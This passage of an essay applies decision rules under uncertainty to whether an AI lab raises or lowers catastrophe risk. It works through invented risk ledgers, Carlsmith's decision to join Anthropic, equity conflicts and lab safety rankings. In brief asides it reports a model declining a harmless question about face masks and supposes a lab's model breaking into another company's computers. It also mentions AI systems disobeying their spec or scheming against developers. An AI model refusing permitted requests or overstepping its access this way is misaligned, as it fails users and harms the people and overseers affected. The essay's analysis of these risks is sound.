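The malaria donation may increase the population by saving lives, which puts the probability that resources run out between 30 and 80 per cent. The probability is 30 per cent with the Make-A-Wish donation, so that donation is worth 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. The malaria donation is worth 15 if the probability is 30 per cent and −60 if it is 80 per cent, so neither donation is better overall. Kollin and colleagues then set future generations aside and count only the effects on the two children. The malaria donation is then worth 10 and the Make-A-Wish donation is worth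 1, so the donor should give to the malaria charity.

The published numbers don't quite produce this result. For future generations, the malaria donation is worth between −70 and 5, and the Make-A-Wish donation is worth exactly 5. The malaria donation is never better for them and usually worse, which settles the comparison in favour of Make-A-Wish under the paper's own definition. The ill child and future generations then form a second maximal bracket-set. This set favours Make-A-Wish, but the set of the two children favours the malaria donation, so there is no ranking between the donations.

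Lowering the bottom of the range from 30 to 20 per cent repairs the example. The malaria donation is then worth between −70 and 20 to future generations, so its sign is unsettled, and the two children form the only maximal bracket-set. The slip doesn't undermine the rule, and the paper says the specific numbers are largely unimportant. But it shows that bracketing, like maximality, can depend on exactly where a credal set ends.

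### Why not drop each unclear effect?

A simpler rule would be to go through the beneficiaries one at a time, drop everyone for whom the comparison is unsettled, and add up the effects on the rest. Kollin and colleagues call this bottom-up bracketing, and they call the three-step rule top-down bracketing. Aldred and Tremlett report that an essay defending a bottom-up version shared second place in the 2026 cluelessness competition.

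The bottom-up version can recommend an option that is certain to be worse in total. Suppose a coin has a completely unknown bias. Option A gives Ann 1 unit of value, and gives 10 to Bob if the coin lands heads or to Cat if it lands tails. Option B gives Ann nothing, and gives 20 to Cat on heads or to Bob on tails. Nobody can say which option is better for Bob or for Cat, so the bottom-up rule ignores them both and recommends A, which is better for Ann. Yet B produces 20 units however the coin lands, while A produces only 11. The top-down rule correctly recommends B, because all three people together form a bracket-set and B is better for them as a group.

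The top-down rule is odd in its own way, because it can rank three options in a circle. Another of the paper's examples involves two people and, again, a coin of unknown bias.

| Option | First person | Second person, heads | Second person, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The comparison between A and B is unsettled for the second person, so the first person's outcome decides it and A beats B. B beats C for the same reason. Nothing is unsettled between C and A, because C's total is higher however the coin lands (10 against 4, and 20 against 12), so C beats A.

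Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing can guide choices without measuring how good the options are. When three options form a circle, a suitable choice rule permits all three. They also adapt bracketing to a series of choices, so that a trader can't lead someone round the circle and leave them with something strictly worse than they started with. In this version, the person first rules out any plan that expected value counts against at some step, then uses bracketing only among the plans that remain. Kollin and colleagues aren't confident that this version is the best one, and suspect it sometimes fails to recommend gathering information when it should.

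These replies may be good enough for someone making a choice, but they don't make bracketing a way to measure net effect. Consider a world with a lab, a world in which it closes and a world in which nobody founded it. The probabilities of catastrophe in these worlds can't form a cycle, with the first lower than the second, the second lower than the third, and the third lower than the first.

### Bracketing an AI lab

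The published rule does little to settle whether a lab makes catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the same people whether competition or bad policy had caused it, so the lab changes each person's risk by its total net effect. If it is indeterminate whether that effect raises or lowers the risk, it is indeterminate for everyone. Setting aside indeterminate effects would then mean setting aside the risk of catastrophe, and we would judge the lab by its other effects on people, such as the usefulness of its products.

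Getting further would require bracketing channels instead of people. Kollin and colleagues suggest extending their idea to other divisions, such as states of the world, events or reasons, though they don't discuss AI labs. The invented ledger can illustrate bracketing by channel in its narrowed version, where *c* = 0.1 × *s* and the total runs from −1.7 to +0.25 points. Suppose the credal set has one distribution for each possible combination of the inputs.

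Competition and shared safety methods both work through the lab's rivals, so we assess them together. Their combined effect is between −1.2 and −0.05 points. If we added policy, we could not tell whether the total effect raised or lowered risk, so we set policy aside and conclude that the lab lowers risk.

But it is also natural to group shared methods with policy, because a practice that rivals adopt may later become a model for legislation. Those two channels add up to between −1.7 and +0.15 points, so their combined sign is indeterminate and we set both aside. That leaves only competition, at 0 to +0.4 points. Competition never lowers risk in this ledger and sometimes raises it, so the lab counts as raising risk under the rule's definition of "better".

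The paper's rule is to give no ranking when maximal bracket-sets disagree. That rule doesn't help here, because each way of dividing the channels gives a definite verdict with no internal conflict, and the two verdicts are opposites. When the three channels are kept separate, competition is a bracket-set but not a maximal one, because competition and shared methods together form a larger one. When shared methods and policy are merged into one channel, that larger bracket-set is no longer available.

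Perhaps we should always divide the channels as finely as possible. Suppose the lab's policy work has two parts. Lobbying that concentrates control over AI raises risk by 0.1 to 0.3 points, and lobbying for outside testing lowers it by 0 to 0.6 points. Together they change risk by −0.5 to +0.3 points, the same range as before.

| Channels | Maximal bracket-sets | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Competition; shared methods; policy | Competition and shared methods (−1.2 to −0.05) | Lowers risk |
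| Competition; shared methods and policy as one | Competition (0 to +0.4) | Does not lower risk |
| Competition; shared methods; lobbying on control; lobbying on testing | Competition, shared methods and lobbying on testing (−1.8 to −0.05); competition and lobbying on control (+0.1 to +0.7) | None |

The lab and the total range are the same in all three rows, and only the channel labels differ. DiGiovanni raises this objection against anyone who considers only the effects they can weigh, because their way of grouping those effects seems arbitrary.

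The original rule has a milder form of the problem, since someone has to decide what counts as a beneficiary. Treating people as the beneficiaries is awkward, because our actions affect who will exist. Kollin and colleagues think that regions of space and time might suit their purposes better. Those regions at least exist independently of the analyst, unlike channels, which the analyst invents. A bracketed verdict on a lab deserves less trust here because, in this ledger, it changes between reasonable groupings.

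### The objection that the omitted effects matter most

Grouping matters more because the omitted effects are often the largest. In the malaria example, the donation is 9 units better for the two children but may be 75 units worse for future generations. Thorstad and Mogensen acknowledge this in their subtitle, which is about how to get away with "ignoring what matters most".

The objection is even stronger for a lab. Suppose a lab's expected effect on the risk is somewhere between −0.25 and +0.80 points, and it then adds a programme certain to cut the risk by 0.01 points. If we treat the programme as a separate channel, it is the only one whose direction we know. Bracketing would therefore rank the world with the lab above the world without it because of that 0.01-point cut, even though the lab's other work might add 80 times as much risk as the programme removes.

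Kollin and colleagues reply that when we are clueless about an effect, it gives us no reason for or against either option, so it can't cancel the reasons we do have. They discuss an opposing argument by the philosopher Brian Hedden, who holds that when two options are incomparable for one person, the reasons on each side aren't equally strong, so there is no tie for another person's interests to break. Kollin and colleagues answer that this assumes a particular account of how reasons combine, which is what is in dispute. That seems fair, but it leaves them without an independent argument for their own account. They say their case for bracketing is that it handles cluelessness in line with common sense.

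Common sense favours bracketing in the malaria case, where a child may die without the donation, but I doubt it favours calling a lab beneficial because of a programme worth 0.01 points.

Greaves and MacAskill answer the objection differently, by denying that the long-run effects are unsettled. They doubt that any reasonable credal set contains a probability distribution under which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. If they are right, a donor needn't set the far future aside. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified, because such efforts can backfire and nobody knows all the ways they might. They conclude that bracketing generally favours near-term causes over attempts to improve the far future. Even if Greaves and MacAskill are right about efforts to reduce AI risk, their claim wouldn't settle the case of a lab, which also builds the technology that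 creates the risk.

A person who has to choose may decide that a partial reason is better than none. But a lab's net effect is the sum of all its channels, so a sum that omits one is a different quantity. In the ledger, the range from −1.2 to −0.05 correctly gives the combined effect of competition and shared methods, and it is wrong only if someone presents it as the lab's net effect.

### Which of a lab's effects have enough evidence?

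An effect belongs in a partial verdict if there is good evidence that it happened, that it wouldn't have happened without the lab, and that it moves the risk in a known direction. Few effects meet all three conditions.

Safety tools that have spread to other companies, such as biological-weapons filters like Anthropic's, come closest to having effects that can be foreseen. They directly lower the risk of misuse, though it is unclear by how much. The filters also have a small, visible drawback. Wiblin thought they might be why Claude had declined to answer his question about how well different face masks work. The evidence doesn't settle whether, as Dai worries, solving a visible problem brings forward the release of more dangerous systems.

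Security is similar, but its benefit depends on the kind of attack. Karnofsky asks us to imagine ten companies with equally capable models. If three of them make their models impossible to steal, the world is hardly any safer, because a government that wants one will steal it from one of the other seven. But if saboteurs have corrupted seven companies' models, having reliable models at the other three is very valuable. Protecting a single lab's models against theft therefore clearly reduces risk, but may be worth very little. Protecting them against sabotage could be worth much more, but it is less certain to reduce risk if fear of sabotage discourages an arms race.

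Documented incidents can also count. If a lab's model breaks into another company's computers, the records may establish both the damage and the lab's responsibility for it. The incident is then evidence that the lab's safeguards can fail, which is a good reason to raise the estimate of the risk from the lab's own models. The incident's effect on the total risk is less clear. Karnofsky thinks a dramatic change in political will is most likely to come from new evidence, such as an incident that makes the danger concrete. A harmful incident could therefore lower the risk of catastrophe by leading governments to act, but nobody should credit the lab with that benefit before they do.

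A verdict that counts only well-documented effects would, for now, leave out the pressure a lab puts on its rivals, because outsiders lack the testing records that would show how much the lab's launches hurry competitors. Such a verdict will tend to include more of the lab's benefits than its harms, even if the harms are larger, because companies announce the safety measures they adopt but have little reason to announce that they cut a test short.

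## Acting on and reporting an unsettled verdict

People often have to act before anyone can tell whether a lab raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. A researcher may have a job offer that expires on Friday, or a board may have to decide whether to launch a finished model. They usually need to know something narrower than the lab's net effect, because neither is choosing between a world with the lab and one in which nobody founded it.

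### Who is choosing, and between what

A job applicant compares the job with their best alternative, and should also consider who would get the job if they turned it down. A funder compares an investment in the lab with other uses of the money. A regulator chooses rules for every lab at once. The lab's board has the widest choice, since it can change how long the lab tests its models, what the lab publishes and whether the lab stays in business.

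Many of these choices are marginal, meaning that they change only a small part of what the lab does. A marginal choice can clearly raise or lower risk even if the direction of the lab's total effect is unclear. In the invented ledger, the total ranges from −1.7 to +1.45 points. Suppose the board can pay engineers to help rivals install the lab's safety methods, which would raise the share of rivals using them by 5 to 10 percentage points. Universal adoption would lower risk by 0.5 to 2 points, so the programme would lower it by 0.025 to 0.2 points. The lab's total would then range from −1.9 to +1.425 points. Its direction would still be unclear, but the programme would lower risk under every assumption in the ledger.

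An option dominates another if it is at least as good however the facts turn out and better in at least one case. According to Manski, decision theorists agree that people should never choose a dominated option. The board should therefore fund the programme if doing so harms nothing else that matters. But if safer products let rivals launch sooner, and the world lost even half a month of preparation as a result, that could add up to 0.1 points of risk, and the sign of the net effect would be unclear again.

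A job applicant needs to know more than the sign of the effect, because a job that lowers risk by 0.001 points is a poor choice for someone who could lower it by 0.003 points elsewhere. In an online discussion of jobs at Anthropic, one participant thought people should worry less about whether such a job does good on balance and more about whether it is the best one open to them. Another advised having two alternative plans you believe in before judging the one you already favour.

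Marginal reasoning can also mislead a group. Suppose a lab employs 100 careful researchers and would replace any one who quit with someone less careful, so each lowers the risk by 0.002 points as long as the others stay. If all 100 quit, the lab would close and the risk would fall by 0.3 points. Each researcher is right that quitting alone would raise the risk, but they would do more good by quitting together. A critic of Anthropic has similarly argued that two companies are harder to stop than one, so closing one lab might be worthwhile as a first step towards closing the others, even if it would achieve little by itself. How much this matters depends on whether people can act together. Regulators have less of this problem because their rules bind all the labs they cover.

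### Rules for choosing when the range includes zero

Someone thinking of founding a new lab does have to judge its whole effect. If the range is again −1.7 to +1.45 points and not founding the lab counts as zero, neither option dominates the other. Manski calls choosing in such cases the fundamentally hard part of deciding under uncertainty. Four rules for choosing follow, each with the option it recommends.

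| Rule | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the worst case (maximin) | +1.45 with the lab, 0 without | Don't found it |
| Minimise the largest regret (minimax regret) | 1.45 with the lab, 1.7 without | Found it |
| Weigh the worst case against the best (Hurwicz criterion) | *w* × 1.45 + (1 − *w*) × (−1.7) with the lab, 0 without | Found it if *w* is below 0.54 |
| Maximality | Better under some distributions, worse under others | No ranking |

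Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available option would have. A founder who starts the lab and gets the worst case has a regret of 1.45 points, because not starting it would have left the risk that much lower. A founder who stays out has a regret of 1.7 points if the lab would have had its best effect. In the Hurwicz criterion, *w* is the weight on the worst case, which expresses caution and is not the probability of that case.

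The worst-case rule appeals to people who think nobody may gamble with others' lives without their consent. But it ignores the possible benefits, and *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats the complaint that the rule is unreasonably pessimistic. For example, the rule would reject a lab whose effect was between −20 and +0.01 points.

The rule's answer can also depend on which option counts as zero. Suppose the lab already exists and closing it would exactly undo its effect. If staying open counts as zero, closing changes the risk by between −1.45 and +1.7 points. Closing now has the worst case, so under the rule, the lab should stay open.

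Comparing total probabilities of catastrophe avoids this, but it also requires knowing the risk without the lab. If that risk is 5 per cent in the circumstances where the lab does most harm and 30 per cent where it does most good, the worst total is 30 per cent without the lab and 28.3 per cent with it, so the rule favours the lab. If the 5 and the 30 are swapped, the worst total is 30 per cent without the lab and 31.45 per cent with it, so the rule opposes the lab. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) points out that if both options might be arbitrarily bad, the rule typically permits every choice.

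Minimax regret doesn't depend on which option counts as zero, and it gives missed benefits the same weight as harms. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* describes it as a reasonable choice when probabilities are hard to state. With only two options, however, the result depends only on whether the middle of the range is above or below zero. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) shows that without randomisation it coincides with the Hurwicz criterion at a weight of one half. The middle of the ledger's range is −0.125 points, so a fairly small change can reverse the answer. If the lab's own models might add as much as 0.5 points, the worst case rises to +1.95 and the minimax-regret choice is not to found the lab.

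Adding an option that nobody takes can also change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose somebody proposes a moratorium on new models, which would lower risk by 0.5 points in the lab's worst case and raise it by 1 point in the lab's best case. The founder's largest regret from starting the lab rises to 1.45 + 0.5 = 1.95 points, because the moratorium would have been better than doing nothing in the worst case. The largest regret is still 1.7 from doing nothing, and it is 2.7 from the moratorium. The rule therefore switches from founding the lab to doing nothing, even though it rejects the moratorium. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) warns that people can exploit this feature to game a planning process. It adds that such rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

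The Hurwicz criterion requires the chooser to state how cautious they are, as a weight on the worst case. This helps two people who disagree see, for example, that one uses 0.4 and the other 0.7. But no evidence about the lab can show which weight is right. Maximality avoids the arbitrary weight by not ranking the options, so the founder has to decide on other grounds.

*Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* concludes that there is no universal concept of the best decision when the data leave only a range of possible effects. A defender of the lab can therefore look at the range and choose minimax regret because it gives the answer they want, and a critic can choose the worst-case rule for the same reason, while both appear to follow a principle. Announcing the rule before calculating the range makes this harder, as does applying the same rule to other choices. For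 example, a critic who rejects the lab because of its worst case should also reject the moratorium, whose worst case adds 1 point of risk.

### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith's account of his move to Anthropic in November 2025 is an unusually full record of a marginal choice under this kind of uncertainty. He was going to help write Claude's "spec", the document that sets out how the model should behave.

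Carlsmith thought that Anthropic was "net positive in expectation for the world". In his view, frontier companies are well placed to do useful things such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models and pressing for good regulation, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He judged that this outweighed the company's part in speeding up the race. He felt worse about the current AI landscape when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he added that one must also imagine what its staff would be doing instead, and that gathering so many safety researchers in one company might itself be harmful. He was less sure of his verdict than he wanted to be.

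In the same post, Carlsmith put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought that Anthropic might play an important role in such a disaster and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. Greg Colbourn, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". But Anthropic could still lower the risk, even if the risk remained appalling. This would be true if the probability of catastrophe were 20 per cent with Anthropic and 21 per cent without it. Carlsmith also thought that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't allow any company to build superintelligence yet, but that compares our world with a better one rather than with the same world without Anthropic.

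His decision didn't depend on the company's total effect, which he called "not a decisive crux". He wrote that, by default, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so a harmful institution is a bad place to work. But one person's work can have the opposite effect. He knew people doing safety work inside institutions he thought much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he believed they were right to be there.

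The case for his job was less certain. He acknowledged that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their spec, which a better spec would do little to prevent. But he argued that a model might also cause a disaster by faithfully following a badly written spec, and that the spec's contents could affect misuse by people seeking power. He also wanted to see from the inside how frontier development works.

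Colbourn also thought Carlsmith's answers to the arguments against joining were much weaker than the arguments themselves. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that Carlsmith simply disagreed with Colbourn about their relative strength. Colbourn then made a better objection, that Carlsmith could do a great deal of good by working instead towards an international treaty to restrain the labs. Carlsmith's post explains why he doesn't think everyone worried about AI should work on restraining it from outside, but he chose not to explain how he compared this job with the other work he could do. Readers therefore can't check that comparison, which is the one that matters most to a job applicant.

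He would consider it a strong reason to leave Anthropic if he couldn't write as much as he wants. The company had agreed that he needs its approval only for public writing about his work there. He would also leave if he concluded that joining was a mistake, though he thought it more likely that he would find something better to do.

He was vaguer about when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. He thought that time might come, and he wished he were more confident that the company would do it. The post doesn't specify what conditions would call for dropping out, and Michael Dickens asked about them. Karnofsky had answered a similar question in his 2025 interview, speaking only for himself. He said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask whether a pause would persuade governments and other companies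 to act or just make them laugh.

### Money and judgement

The sharpest exchange about Carlsmith's move concerned the Anthropic equity he would receive as part of his pay. A critic argued that someone helping to judge whether Claude is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the equity anyway, because he could donate some of it and because he valued the freedom and security it would give him and his family, but he said he might give it up later.

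Another Anthropic employee said in the same thread that equity hardly affected his decisions. He had pledged half of it to charity, and he couldn't remember thinking about its value when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. He thought friends and colleagues distort people's judgement far more. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, so failing to notice a bias is weak evidence against it.

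The employee also argued that colleagues who share his charitable aims hold so much equity that he would want Anthropic to prosper even if he had none. If so, the problem is larger, because people who hold no shares, including some outside the company, may also hope that its success is good for the world.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, offers a contrast. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. This makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing, but it doesn't make his judgement correct, and he still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to do so later,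 a forecast that a shareholder could share.

### What a verdict should report

Carlsmith's readers can at least see what he thought and why he might be biased. A published verdict on a lab should make it possible to check the rest as well. It should state:

1. the counterfactual, such as a world in which the lab closes today;
2. the target, meaning the outcome and the date by which it might happen;
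3. the range for the net effect, starting with the widest and giving a reason for each step that narrows it;
4. the inputs that decide the sign;
5. the effects left out, with a guess at how large they could be;
6. the decision rule, if the author recommends an action, and whether they chose it before seeing the range;
7. the author's interests, including jobs, shares, friends and past public positions;
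8. the evidence that would change the verdict.

Karnofsky's disclosure in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* is a good model for the seventh item. He wrote that he had a significant conflict of interest "that isn't going away". He explained that he wouldn't be impartial even if his wife gave up her Anthropic equity, because he would still be married to the company's president.

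A short verdict on the invented lab could read:

> The lab's effect on the probability of catastrophe by 2100 is between −1.7 and +1.45 percentage points, compared with a world in which nobody founded it. Whether it raises or lowers risk is indeterminate and depends most on its lobbying and on how much it speeds up its rivals. The range excludes the risk from the lab's own models, which could add up to 0.5 points. Under maximality, the decision rule I chose before calculating the range, neither world is better. I own no shares in AI companies, but two close friends work at this one. I would call the lab risk-raising if the world loses at least four months, each lost month adds at least 0.15 points, at most a fifth of rivals use its safety methods, and its lobbying doesn't lower risk. I would call it risk-reducing if the world loses at most one month, at least half of rivals use the methods,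 its lobbying does no harm, and its own models add less than 0.05 points.

The conditions at the end follow from the ledger. In the risk-raising case, the lowest possible total is 4 × 0.15 − 0.2 × 2 + 0 = +0.2 points. In the risk-lowering case, the highest is 1 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.5 + 0 = −0.05 points before counting the lab's own models. Writing the conditions down in advance makes it harder for the author to explain away inconvenient evidence.

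By this standard, Carlsmith's post does well in disclosing his interests and stating what would make him leave, but it gives no range or date for the company's effect. That omission is understandable in a personal explanation of a career move, but it would be a serious gap in a report meant for funders or regulators.

### Why a ranking can be firmer than a sign

People can sometimes be more confident about how labs rank than about whether any one lab raises or lowers risk, because some of the uncertainty is the same for every lab. Suppose labs A and B compete equally hard, and having either one at the frontier changes the risk by the same amount, somewhere between −1 and +2 points. Lab A also has better security, which lowers the risk by a further 0.1 to 0.3 points, so its total effect is between −1.3 and +1.9 points. Either lab could be raising or lowering the risk, but A is better than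 B by at least 0.1 points whatever the shared effect is.

The ranking becomes uncertain if only one of the labs has an unknown effect. If A's reputation for safety makes governments less willing to regulate, and this adds as much as 0.5 points of risk, the difference between A and B runs from −0.3 to +0.4, so either lab could be better. The online respondent who scored Anthropic at −75 and an average company at −100 worried about this.

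Published rankings mostly avoid such effects by grading what companies do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had seven experts grade nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Out of a possible 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, and no other company scored above 1.32. No company got better than a D+ for its preparations against existential risk. A year earlier, AI Lab Watch (2025) also ranked Anthropic first, with 27 per cent, but put DeepMind second with 21 and OpenAI third with 17.

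Two rankings with the same leader are better evidence than one, though both depend on how the graders weigh different practices. DeepMind beat Anthropic in three of AI Lab Watch's seven categories, including the one for planning and the one for preventing AI systems from scheming against their developers. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and finds it hard to distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. Anthropic's lead comes partly from its transparency, so its lead in safety itself may be somewhat smaller.

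Neither ranking measures how much a company speeds up its rivals. The company with the best safety practices could do the most harm overall if it were also the strongest competitor. A customer who will buy from one of these companies anyway, and whose money will barely affect the race, can reasonably use the rankings to choose between them. Someone deciding whether to help found another lab also needs to know how competition among labs affects risk, which the rankings leave out.
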